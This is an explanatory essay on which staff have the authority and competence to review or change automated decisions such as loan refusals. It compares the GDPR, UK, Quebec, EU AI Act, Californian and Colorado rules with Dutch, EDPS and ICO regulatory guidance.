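# Who in an organisation has the authority to change an automated decision

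## The requirement and the problem of rank

An automated decision is an outcome about a person that software produces or recommends, such as a refused loan or a blocked account. Organisations adopt such software for speed and scale. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, credits automation with quicker and more consistent decisions. It also warns that errors caused by out-of-date data can quickly affect large numbers of people.

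Many lawmakers require automated decisions to involve a person with the authority to change them, but few specify who in the organisation that person should be. Senior staff have the power to reverse the software's decisions but cannot look at every case. The junior staff who can may lack that power or be afraid to use it.

An imaginary lender uses software that refuses 10,000 loan applications a month. The reviewer, who examines the software's output, could be a clerk who handles applications all day, the team leader who manages the clerks, or the head of credit, who runs the whole lending operation. The clerk would be a front-line reviewer, and the other two would be senior reviewers. Nobody at the firm would dispute the head of credit's right to reverse a refusal, but it would be less clear whether the clerk had that right.

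Lending is a fair test case. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a serious automated decision. Finance also uses automated decision-making more than most industries. In 2024, 1% of UK businesses reported using it, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment. In finance, 75% of firms reported using AI, and 55% of those AI applications involved automated decisions of some kind. Only 2% of the automated uses in finance were fully autonomous, which implies that a person was involved somewhere in nearly all the others.

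### Before the decision and after it

Human involvement means that a person takes part in an automated decision before it takes effect. For example, a lender's software marks an application for refusal, and a reviewer looks at it before the applicant hears anything. In a review on request, a reviewer examines the case again after the applicant has received the refusal and challenged it.

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's local councils, gives these two jobs separate legal purposes. Human involvement determines whether a decision is solely automated, which it is if that involvement is missing or only token. Special rules in Article 22 of the GDPR apply to solely automated decisions that seriously affect the individual, and review on request is one of the safeguards in those rules.

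The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), issued jointly by the EU's national data protection authorities, use two online loan applications to show which decisions are solely automated. In the first, a human decides whether to lend, using a computer-produced profile. In the second, which is the only solely automated decision of the two, an algorithm decides and the applicant gets the answer automatically, with no meaningful human assessment beforehand.

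Human involvement counts only if it happens after the software has produced a result and before that result reaches the applicant. The law firm Shoosmiths points out that a result is just as automated when a person enters the input data, so a clerk who keys in an applicant's salary has not reviewed the decision. Burges Salmon, another law firm, reads the ICO's 2026 draft guidance as requiring a reviewer to assess each application while the outcome can still change.

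Human involvement requires a reviewer to consider every refusal, so the hours of work rise with the number of refusals the software produces. A head of credit who inspects a sample of 60 out of 10,000 refusals has taken part in only those 60 decisions. The hours for review on request depend on how many people object, which is normally a fraction of the total. The Article 29 Working Party conceded that routine human involvement can be impractical or impossible at high volume, and gave the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post. Shoosmiths argue that recent UK reforms, which keep review on request, weaken the incentive to involve a person before a decision is made, except where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records.

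### "Authority and competence to change the decision"

The standard description of the reviewer comes from the same European guidelines. The Article 29 Working Party wrote that oversight has to be more than a token gesture and should come from "someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision". It adopted the guidelines on 3 October 2017 and revised them on 6 February 2018. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them in *Endorsement 1/2018* (2018) on the day the GDPR began to apply.

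The Article 29 Working Party kept the phrase when it revised its guidelines, but changed the words around it. The 2017 version used the phrase to explain what would qualify as "human intervention", the GDPR's term for what an applicant can demand after a refusal. The 2018 version has "human involvement" instead, which ties the phrase to the stage before the decision takes effect. The Working Party also narrowed what the reviewer has to consider, from all the available input and output data to all the relevant data.

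For review on request, the 2018 guidelines say the reviewer needs "appropriate authority and capability", which is almost the same phrase. Capability and competence seem to mean much the same thing here. The ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, British guidance for law enforcement bodies, applies the original phrase to intervention after the decision, when the individual has one month to ask for a review. In practice, much the same standard applies at both stages, and none of these passages mentions seniority.

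The idea predates the phrase. It appears in the explanatory notes to a bill before the Deutscher Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, that led to a reform of credit scoring in 2009. According to the notes, a lender could not escape the rules by adding a more or less formal handling step after the software had finished if the person handling it had no authority (*Befugnis*), or too little data, to depart from the automated result.

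The famous phrase comes from guidelines that regulators wrote to interpret the GDPR, not from the GDPR itself. *Clarity, Surprises, and Further Questions* (Veale and Edwards, 2018), a legal commentary on the first version of the guidelines, found that the Working Party at times seemed to be "making or extending rules" rather than just interpreting them, including on the nature of solely automated decisions.

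### What the reviewer has to have

A reviewer can have authority without competence, or the reverse. Authority is the power to change the outcome, and competence is the knowledge and skill to judge whether it ought to change. In lending, competence includes knowing how much one missed payment matters, what the credit score leaves out and where the software tends to go wrong. A head of credit who arrived last month from another industry has plenty of authority but perhaps not much competence. A clerk with eight years on the desk may have the competence but little authority.

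The terms can be confusing because some regulators use them differently. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), uses "competence" for the power to alter the outcome and treats knowledge as part of training. In that sense, a prison officer has no competence over a parole decision, however well the officer knows the prisoner, because a judge makes that decision.

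Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, which a person gets from the law, a job description or a written delegation. Real authority is effective control over the outcome, which depends on information, time and freedom from reprisal as well as the right to decide.

A memo from the head of credit can give every clerk formal authority to reverse refusals without giving them much real authority. Their screens may show a score but no reasons, or they may have only 40 seconds for each case. They may also have to justify every reversal to the team leader, but not a decision to let a refusal stand.

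A clerk with no right to decide anything can also in effect make the decisions, if the team leader signs every one of the clerk's recommendations unread. A senior post does not guarantee real authority. A head of credit who scrolls through 200 refusals in a spreadsheet before a meeting has the right to change any of them, but no practical way of knowing which ones to change.

The guidelines support both senses. "Authority" sounds like something an organisation can confer in writing. But in the preceding paragraph, the Article 29 Working Party rules out anyone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles "without any actual influence on the result", and whether someone has influence depends on what happens in practice.

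### The arithmetic of review

At 10 minutes a case, a full review of the lender's 10,000 monthly refusals takes about 1,667 hours. If each reviewer has 120 hours a month for reviewing, the lender needs 14 reviewers, and more if they also review approvals.

A head of credit with 10 hours a month to spare can review 60 cases, or 0.6% of the 10,000 refusals. Reviewing all of them in that time would leave 3.6 seconds for each. A team leader with 40 hours can review only 240 cases, or 2.4%.

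If cases are reviewed only on request and 3% of refused applicants ask, there are 300 cases to review. These take 50 hours, less than half of one reviewer's month, which the team leader and the head of credit could just about cover between them.

The 10 minutes are an assumption, and a lender could argue for more or less.

| Minutes per case | Hours to review all 10,000 refusals | Reviewers needed, at 120 hours each | Refusals the head of credit reaches in 10 hours | Hours to review 300 requests |
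|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 5 | 200 (2%) | 15 |
| 10 | 1,667 | 14 | 60 (0.6%) | 50 |
| 30 | 5,000 | 42 | 20 (0.2%) | 150 |

The head of credit never gets past 2%, even at a speed that leaves little time to read an application. At the fastest speeds in the table, review starts to become the token gesture that the Working Party ruled out. The AEPD gives the example of a reviewer who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, which works out at 21 pages a minute. Such a person may have full authority and training and still not be reviewing anything.

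Ten minutes may well be too short for a review on request. The Article 29 Working Party expects a thorough assessment of all the relevant data, including anything new the applicant has sent. At 30 minutes each, the 300 requests take 150 hours, which is more than one full-time reviewer can do, and the two managers can no longer handle them alone.

The 3% request rate is the least certain of these figures. It depends on whether refused applicants know they can ask and on how easy the lender makes it, and the lender has considerable control over both. At a rate of 0.6%, the head of credit could handle every request personally. A rate that low might be due to good decisions, or to applicants having trouble finding the form.

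### Rank, written power or practice

This lender therefore cannot realistically have senior staff review every refusal. How much that matters depends on whether the requirement concerns a person's rank, their written powers, or what they can do in practice.

If the required authority depends on rank, and only the head of credit ranks high enough, only 60 of the lender's 10,000 monthly decisions have human involvement. The other 9,940 are solely automated, whatever the clerks do. The lender would need 167 heads of credit to cover all 10,000. More plausibly, it would give up on human involvement, accept the rules for solely automated decisions and review decisions on request.

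If a written power is enough, the lender can quickly solve the problem by sending the memo to the clerks, and an auditor can ask to see it. But the memo wouldn't stop the lender from limiting the clerks to 40 seconds a case the next day.

If the test is what the reviewer can do in practice, the lender can't rely on the job title or the memo. It would have to show that its clerks had the information, time and protection to reverse a refusal, and perhaps that they sometimes did so. This is much harder to prove, because a clerk who reverses almost nothing may be powerless or may be working with software that is almost always right. General surveys don't help much either. In figures that the ICO cites, 84% of organisations using AI say they check its outputs and 67% report significant checking, but these figures don't show who does the checking or what happens when that person disagrees with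 the software.

A reviewer may need a written power to change an automated decision, but may also need more than that. Without the power, a clerk who has time and knowledge can only recommend a change. Rank may matter indirectly, if people low in a hierarchy are too vulnerable to repercussions to use a power they hold on paper. Finding out whether they are requires evidence of what reviewers at different levels did when the software was wrong, because the wording of a statute cannot settle it.

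## What statutes and regulations say about the reviewer

Of the ten European and North American laws and binding rules below, several require the person who reviews an individual case to have authority, one requires a clinical licence, and another requires two people for a certain kind of check. None requires the reviewer to be a manager. Where the rules specify a senior post, its holder approves a whole system or certifies an audit.

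The exact wording still affects whether the imaginary lender's clerks can do the job at all and whether the memo would be enough.

### A human, but no particular one

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It implies a reviewer but does not mention one, since a decision is "based solely on automated processing" when no such person is involved.

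Article 22(3) covers cases where an organisation may automate the decision anyway, because a contract makes it necessary or the individual has explicitly consented. The individual can then demand "human intervention on the part of the controller". The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data, here the lender. The lender must provide a human but can choose who. Article 22(3) doesn't require that person to have authority or competence, which is why the Working Party's guidelines matter so much. Read literally, it would allow the lender to use a receptionist who reread the refusal and confirmed it, though a court would be unlikely to read it that way.

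The UK had the same article until the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

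Parliament did little to define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. That factor concerns how much of the work the software does, and Parliament listed no factor about the reviewer.

Article 22C keeps the EU's phrase for review on request, "human intervention on the part of the controller", without adding "meaningful". The Act's parallel rules for law enforcement bodies are stricter. A police force that withholds the usual safeguards, for example to protect an investigation, must itself reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement.

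The Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". If that test applied to the lender, all 10,000 monthly refusals could go out unread and still not count as entirely automated, as long as a clerk had the chance to stop them. A clerk who could only recommend changes would also be enough, because a recommendation can influence a decision.

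Quebec's private-sector privacy act is more specific about the reviewer. Under section 12.1, in force since September 2023, someone who receives an exclusively automated decision must have the chance to submit observations to a member of the organisation's personnel who is "in a position to review the decision". Quebec's privacy act for public bodies has a matching rule.

"Member of the personnel" in section 12.1 seems narrower than the European wording, which might allow a lender to use an outside contractor. The French version says the person must be *en mesure de réviser*, meaning able to review or revise, though the English "in a position to" could suggest a place in the hierarchy. A clerk who can't open the file or alter the result can't do that, whatever their job title. Section 12.1 gives the applicant a right to address this person but doesn't expressly oblige the person to reopen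 the decision.

### Authority without a rank

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that builds a system and the organisation that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer. Article 14 requires the builder of a high-risk system to enable the people overseeing it to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. Software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness is generally high-risk, so a lender's supplier would have to provide a working override, and the lender would have to give someone the authority to use it.

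Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act puts wording close to the Working Party's phrase into binding legislation, but applies it to people who oversee the system rather than people who review individual decisions. It does not require a human to look at every output. A head of credit who monitored the software's overall behaviour and stepped in when something looked wrong might satisfy it, even if nearly all the individual refusals remained solely automated under the GDPR.

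The lender doesn't have to comply with either provision yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone systems, including those for credit and employment, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

The Omnibus also weakened the related duty on organisations to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. Organisations now only have to take measures to support that understanding. Nothing in the recitals explaining this change indicates that Articles 14 and 26 were reworded, so the requirement for trained overseers with authority appears to remain, but to apply from a later date.

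The EU's Platform Work Directive is the only law discussed here that expressly protects the reviewer from reprisal, although the "necessary support" required by the AI Act might include such protection. The directive covers companies that organise work through an app, such as food delivery firms, and EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Under Article 10, staff who oversee automated decisions must have the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override those decisions. They must also have protection from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work.

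A courier who loses an account may never deal with these protected overseers. Article 10 requires "a human being" to take any decision to suspend or close an account, but doesn't specify that person's powers. Article 11 gives the courier a contact person with whom to discuss and clarify the facts and reasons for the decision. The contact person must have authority too, but only as much as that function requires. The courier can ask the company to review the decision and must get a written reply within two weeks, but the directive doesn't specify who carries out the review.

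The most exact wording is in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that automate significant decisions must comply with the rules on those decisions from 1 January 2027, according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

Those rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a business avoids them if its decisions have human involvement. The definition of human involvement, which the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes, requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to analyse it together with any other relevant information, and to have "the authority to make or change the decision" based on that analysis. Kegler Brown, another law firm, points out that a decision has no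 human involvement under the rules if it does not meet all three requirements.

The business must then notify consumers and generally let them opt out of the automated process. It can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. California thus calls for a person with authority both before and after the decision, but at either stage a business can do without one if it accepts heavier duties. According to the National Law Review, a business must describe the reviewer's role to consumers if, for example, the reviewer lacks sufficient authority to overrule the output.

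During the consultation on the rules, some commenters wanted the definition to require "sufficient authority, resources, and time". The California Privacy Protection Agency refused, explaining in *FSOR Appendix B*, a set of replies to public comments, that the duty to analyse the output already includes "devoting the necessary time and resources". If that is right, a clerk who has 40 seconds per case fails the test for lack of analysis, however much authority the memo gives them. The agency also rejected a proposal to drop the review of each individual result and ask only whether the reviewer had the knowledge to analyse outputs when appropriate, a standard that a head of credit who samples 60 refusals a month could have met.

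In practice, a lender might not be subject to the Californian rules anyway, because the underlying statute exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, so the definition matters more to employers and landlords.

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required an appeal with human review where technically feasible, but it did not describe the reviewer. The state repealed that act before its main duties began. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), became law on 14 May 2026 and defines "meaningful human review". The reviewer is an individual "designated by the deployer" with authority to "approve, modify, or override" the decision. The reviewer must have training, consider the relevant primary evidence available, and have enough information to understand the output's limitations and the main factors behind it.

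The reviewer also must not "default to the system output". This condition concerns how the reviewer behaves, so no memo or training course can satisfy it in advance. A lender that gave a clerk every power on the list would still fall short if the clerk upheld the system's refusals without examining them.

Applicants can ask for this review after an adverse decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". That limit may matter more than the definition before it. The imaginary lender could argue that reviewing 300 requests a month costs too much. The Colorado General Assembly's bill summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), describes a right to human review without mentioning the limit.

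The duties start on 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for the state's attorney general to adopt rules clarifying them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay the law. Consumers can't sue directly under the law. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a business 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking action.

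In the EU, the UK and California, the special rules on automated decisions don't apply if a genuine reviewer is involved before the decision is made, so the lender gains by showing that its clerks have real power. Colorado's law doesn't create the same incentive, because it covers any output that materially influences a decision, including a score or recommendation that a human then considers. Having a clerk with real power consider the output wouldn't remove the applicant's right to a review afterwards.

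### A licence, a headcount or an office

California's health insurance law has the clearest rule about who the reviewer must be. Since January 2025, software used by health plans may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that decision. The law already restricted these decisions to clinicians before legislators extended the rule to cover software.

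The health law restricts who can refuse a request, whereas the laws on authority cover who can change an outcome. A clerk at a health plan can approve a scan but can't deny one for lack of medical need. A newly licensed physician meets the law's test, but the plan's chief executive doesn't without a licence. The same approach in lending would let the software approve loans by itself but require a qualified credit officer, of any grade, for every refusal.

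Article 20(6) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to decide users' complaints about its decisions to remove a post or suspend an account under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means. It doesn't specify the qualification, and the staff need only supervise, so the platform can apparently use software or less qualified people for much of the work. Article 20 also requires the platform to reverse a decision when the complaint gives it enough reason to, but doesn't expressly require any individual to have the power to do so.

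Article 14(5) of the AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. No one may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Neither has to be senior to the other. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Those are some of the main uses of the technology, so the rule could end up applying to few cases.

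Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, sorts automated systems into four impact levels, from those whose decisions have brief and reversible effects to those whose decisions have irreversible ones. At levels I and II, a system can decide by itself. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, but the directive does not specify that person's grade. It does specify who must approve a system before the department starts using it. The deputy head, the department's top civil servant, approves systems at level III, and the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, approves those at level IV.

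As the stakes rise, more senior staff must approve the system, but a caseworker can still review individual cases. This division is practical because there are many more cases to review than systems to approve.

### The wording side by side

| Law | Who reviews | What power | Which decisions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A human "on the part of the controller" | None stated | Solely automated, with significant effects | In force |
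| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | The same, with "meaningful" involvement beforehand | None stated | Solely automated, with significant effects | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| Quebec privacy act, section 12.1 | A member of the organisation's personnel | Ability to review the decision | Exclusively automated | In force |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | People the deployer assigns | Authority to oversee, with the means to override | Outputs of high-risk systems, including credit scoring | Stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 |
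| AI Act, Article 14(5) | At least two people | Authority to confirm a match | Remote biometric identification | From 2 December 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Staff the platform puts in charge of oversight | Authority to override, with protection from reprisal | Decisions about platform workers | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | A "human reviewer" | Authority to make or change the decision | Significant decisions, such as hiring and housing | Duties from 1 January 2027 |
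| Colorado SB 26-189 | An individual the deployer designates | Authority to approve, modify or override | Adverse decisions that software materially influenced | Duties from 1 January 2027, subject to any delay |
| California health insurance law | A licensed, competent clinician | Sole power to refuse on medical grounds | Medical necessity | In force since January 2025 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | "Appropriately qualified staff" | Supervision | Complaints about content and accounts | In force |
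| Canada's directive | A human, unspecified | The final decision | Federal decisions at impact levels III and IV | In force |

The more recent laws on authority define the reviewer's power more specifically than Article 22 did, but not the reviewer's position. A clerk could be the reviewer under every law in the table except the health insurance law, and a clerk who was a nurse with the right expertise could qualify under that one too. A head of credit who didn't understand the software's output would fail California's test, even with full authority to change the decision.

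### Whether a clerk and a manager can share the job

Many organisations would prefer to split the review between two people. A clerk studies an automated refusal and recommends reversing it, and a team leader with the power to reverse it signs the recommendation. Together they have everything the laws require of a reviewer.

California's definition doesn't obviously allow this. It requires "the human reviewer" to analyse the output and also have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. Here the clerk did the analysis, but the authority belongs to the team leader, who didn't do it. Colorado's definition also describes one individual who both holds the power and considers the evidence. On a literal reading, the lender must either give the clerk the power or have the team leader redo the analysis. A regulator might accept two people working closely together, but the lender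 would be relying on the regulator's goodwill.

The European texts leave more room for several people to share the review. The AI Act refers to people in the plural and could allow a team whose members have different strengths. Under the Digital Services Act, one person can supervise work that someone else does. Quebec requires only that the applicant's observations reach a person who is able to review the decision, so the lender can have someone else prepare the file.

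The texts are harder to apply when the reviewer's authority is limited. If the clerk may reverse refusals of loans up to $5,000 but must pass larger ones to the team leader, the status of a decision can be determined from the size of the loan. If the team leader must instead countersign every reversal and has never declined to, the clerk always gets the desired outcome but can't produce it alone. Whether that clerk has "authority to make or change the decision" depends on whether the phrase means formal or real authority, which the texts don't specify.

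The statutes and regulations also mostly do not cover what happens to a clerk who changes automated decisions more often than the team leader would like. Only the Platform Work Directive addresses this directly, and it doesn't apply to lenders' decisions about borrowers.

### Is the silence on rank deliberate?

One could argue that legislators left out rank on purpose, because they cared about what the reviewer can do and wanted each organisation to pick the person. The best support comes from California, where the regulations that define human involvement also specify a rank for a different task. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, a member of the "executive management team" must certify that the business has completed its cybersecurity audit. An earlier draft required a signature from the board or governing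 body, but the agency lowered the required rank. Officials who had just debated how senior an audit's signatory should be presumably knew they could ask the same about a reviewer.

The agency also called its definition of human involvement a "performance-based standard". It defended another part of the definition by explaining that the rules had to suit many factual situations and industries. Requiring the reviewer to hold a particular rank would make that harder, because a lender with four employees may have no team leader, and a bank employee with the title "manager" may supervise no one.

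The AI Act and Colorado's law both deliberately leave the choice of reviewer to the organisation. Article 26(3) of the AI Act comes close to making this explicit by preserving the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities when it puts human oversight in place. Colorado's phrase "designated by the deployer" has much the same effect.

The argument is weaker elsewhere. The Californian commenters asked for more time and resources for reviewers, so the agency's reply shows that it rejected extra wording on those points, not that it considered and rejected a minimum rank. The contrast with the audit certificate may simply reflect workload, since an executive can sign one certificate a year but not thousands of decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't require the human to have any authority, so it probably doesn't reflect a considered view about rank. Its drafters seem to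 have been concerned with whether a human took part, and Quebec's legislators went only a little further.

The lack of a rule on what kind of person the reviewer must be looks deliberate in the AI Act and Colorado, probably deliberate in California, and more like an oversight in the GDPR. Lawmakers seem to require a licence when they are worried about competence, as in health insurance, and a senior office when they want someone to answer for a whole system or programme. When they want a reviewer who can change an individual outcome, they seem to require that power directly.

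The UK could still settle the matter without another Act. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations, if both Houses of Parliament approve, describing when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. For example, the regulations could count review by a trained clerk with written authority to reverse refusals, or exclude review by anyone who needs a manager's signature.

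## How regulators interpret authority

Data protection authorities enforce the rules on automated decisions, and several have published advice on what a reviewer of these decisions needs. Most of this advice is not binding, some is still in draft, and a court could disagree with all of it. But a lender that ignored its regulator's advice would be taking a considerable risk.

The most detailed discussion of authority is in *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a consultation draft that the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, or AP) issued in March 2025. The AP wrote it mainly for organisations that want to avoid solely automated decisions, but considered the advice relevant to review on request too.

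### Permission to overrule, and using it

The AP says that organisations must allow reviewers to overrule the algorithm, and that reviewers must actually do so when necessary. It adds that a reviewer "might be formally authorized to go against the algorithm" but still face obstacles that make the review less meaningful.

The AP illustrates this with a manager who receives an email from monitoring software reporting that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees immediately that the software has linked the alert to the wrong employee, but has never received instructions on how to change anything in the system, so the error may well stand despite the manager's rank.

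The AP put this under authority, though one could also call it a lack of training, and therefore of competence. Its choice suggests that it counts the practical means of making a change as part of the power to make it. The same problem would affect a head of credit who had never used the lender's override screen, but not a clerk who used it every day.

The AP also says that reviewers in a strongly hierarchical organisation may not feel free to go against the software, and that harsh punishment for mistakes can make them reluctant to do so. It cites Polish job centres, where staff who feared punishment rarely departed from an algorithm's result.

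The AP's solution is a little awkward. It says that organisations should not punish reviewers for mistakes, but that reviewers may still face consequences for incorrect decisions and the organisation should be able to check the quality of their work. It doesn't explain how consequences differ from punishment. If a clerk reverses a refusal and the borrower defaults, the team leader can go through the file with the clerk as feedback. But if the default reduces the clerk's bonus, that is hard to see as anything but punishment, and the clerk will probably reverse fewer refusals in future. Upholding a wrong refusal is much less risky for the clerk, because nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

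Managers can also narrow a reviewer's authority without withdrawing it. In another of the AP's examples, a firm that assesses insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Each reviewer can still approve any particular claim, but the instruction limits how many they can approve overall.

The AP suggests checking whether reviewers have real authority by asking how often they override the algorithm, how easy it is to do so, whether a written policy covers it and whether they face negative consequences for it. It treats the override rate as a starting point for investigation, not as sufficient evidence of authority.

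The AP also suggests "mystery-shopping", which means deliberately giving reviewers misleading data or wrong outputs to check whether they object. This would help to explain why a clerk reverses almost nothing. If the lender planted 50 obviously wrong refusals and the clerk upheld 45 of them, good software couldn't explain the low reversal rate. The clerk might have been afraid to object or simply inattentive, so the lender would still have to ask why. The AP also warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly.

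### The consultation and the final guidance

In May 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) published an anonymised summary of the responses to its consultation on meaningful human intervention, which came from government bodies, companies, trade associations, foundations and academics, among others (*Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst*, 2025).

One respondent argued that larger organisations should appoint a high-level person to be responsible for the algorithmic decision-making process. This is the only call for seniority in the summary, and it concerns the overall process rather than individual cases. The lender's head of credit could hold that post without reversing a single refusal. The summary also records the view that managers, as well as reviewers, need training.

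Other respondents worried that individual reviewers could be blamed for errors that often result from wider choices about the system. They warned that the reviewer's presence may then make the system look legitimate while making it harder to hold anyone to account. The AP had already written in the draft that responsibility should not lie with the reviewer alone, but several respondents asked how to keep reviewers from bearing it alone.

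Another respondent recommended a written escalation procedure that sets out the steps a reviewer can take when in doubt about the algorithm or its results. This would help unsure reviewers, but if they had to escalate every disagreement, the procedure would show that they had authority only to raise concerns, not to change decisions.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) released the final guidance in July 2025. Its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), lists the same four areas as the draft: people, technology and design, process, and governance. Respondents had asked what counts as a "decision" and when a decision affects someone significantly. The final guidance leaves both questions open. The AP described the guidance as practical and educational, and promised further work on the key concepts that year. The remarks on hierarchy and punishment come from the draft, so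 an organisation should check the final text before relying on them.

In August 2025 the AP wrote to the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, asking for a plan to examine more than 100 tools that select cases for extra attention. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), an annex to that letter, refers to the July guidance for what counts as meaningful human intervention. The Belastingdienst had reported human involvement for more than three-quarters of the tools and none for almost 15%. The AP told it to assess whether the reported involvement was meaningful.

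In its response, the Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) listed three serious concerns that the Dutch data protection authority (AP) had raised. One was that meaningful human involvement was not always present, or that the Belastingdienst had not yet been able to demonstrate it. Even purely educational guidance can affect what a regulator asks an organisation to prove.

### Authority as a false assumption

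The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in 2025. The advisory paper expressly offers no legal interpretation. It examines why oversight fails in practice, so it is more useful on real authority than on formal authority.

The EDPS defines the reviewer, whom it calls an operator, as a properly trained person with "enough authority to override the system's decisions". It also says it is a common misconception that operators have the authority to decide. The two statements are consistent if the definition describes the reviewer an organisation should have, and the misconception is assuming that anyone appointed to the role has that authority.

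The EDPS gives two reasons why a reviewer who is allowed to override a decision might not do so. They may fear the consequences, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right, or they may feel unqualified, especially when the system works on complex or specialised data. A promise not to punish reviewers might reduce the fear, but it wouldn't help those who assume the system's decision is based on knowledge they lack.

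The paper's main example is the 2020 exam results in England. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The example shows that people can sit on an official body without having any power over the result. It doesn't fit the misconception very well, though, because an advisory group is different from a reviewer who handles individual grades.

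Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically issued welfare debt notices, is a closer match. The EDPS writes that staff had the theoretical power and the understanding to override the notices, but management told them to put throughput ahead of accuracy. It calls this a problem of intentions rather than authority.

The EDPS writes that reviewers can exercise agency only if they do not fear "implicit or explicit consequences" from their organisation for overriding the system. Taken literally, this would disqualify almost anyone who has a manager. The Dutch draft is more workable here because it accepts that organisations will check reviewers' work and focuses on what happens after a mistake.

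### The British test

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is draft guidance, updated on 31 March to reflect the UK's new law. Compared with the Dutch draft, it focuses less on obstacles and more on what a reviewer must do in each case.

The ICO expects the reviewer to be able to influence the outcome and, separately, to have "discretion and authority to alter the decision". The reviewer should also be suitably trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should consider the relevant data. The organisation should record how the reviewer was involved.

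Listing influence and authority separately affects a clerk who can only make recommendations. A recommendation can influence the outcome, which would satisfy the weaker test the UK applies to its intelligence services. But it doesn't alter the decision, so the clerk seems to fall short of the ICO's test.

"Discretion" may also add a requirement. Suppose the lender lets clerks reverse a refusal only when the applicant's salary was entered wrongly. The clerks have authority to change those decisions, but they are applying a rule and can't judge whether a refusal was unfair for another reason. The ICO doesn't discuss such a case, but the word "discretion" would be redundant if authority alone were enough.

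### The official who handles the case

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), came closest to naming a particular reviewer in its 2024 advice to the state secretary for taxation, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*. The government had asked how Article 22 of the GDPR applied to software that selects tax returns and benefit applications for checking. The AP gave a legal opinion and did not investigate what officials were doing.

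The reviewer in the advice is the *behandelend ambtenaar*, the official handling the case, who must know how the selection rule or algorithm works and how it shapes the final decision. The official must be able to judge whether the software selected the case correctly, and so prevent or change the consequences if necessary. If the computer in effect decides who gets a home visit, and the official doesn't know exactly how the selection works, the decision is still solely automated.

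The official handling a case is normally a front-line reviewer, and the advice does not require a manager to intervene. The AP says much more about the official's knowledge than about the official's power, which may be because Dutch administrative law already requires anyone who takes a formal decision to have the legal power to take it.

### Whether sampling counts as human involvement

Senior staff could play a much larger part if reviewing a sample counted as human involvement in all the decisions. The head of credit could then read 60 refusals a month, and that review would count for all 10,000.

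In its draft, the ICO says the person involved should apply its criteria every time they make a decision about someone. It considers ad hoc spot checks insufficient because the decisions left unchecked have no meaningful human involvement. The same reason applies to a lender's carefully designed sample, since the cases outside it also go unchecked.

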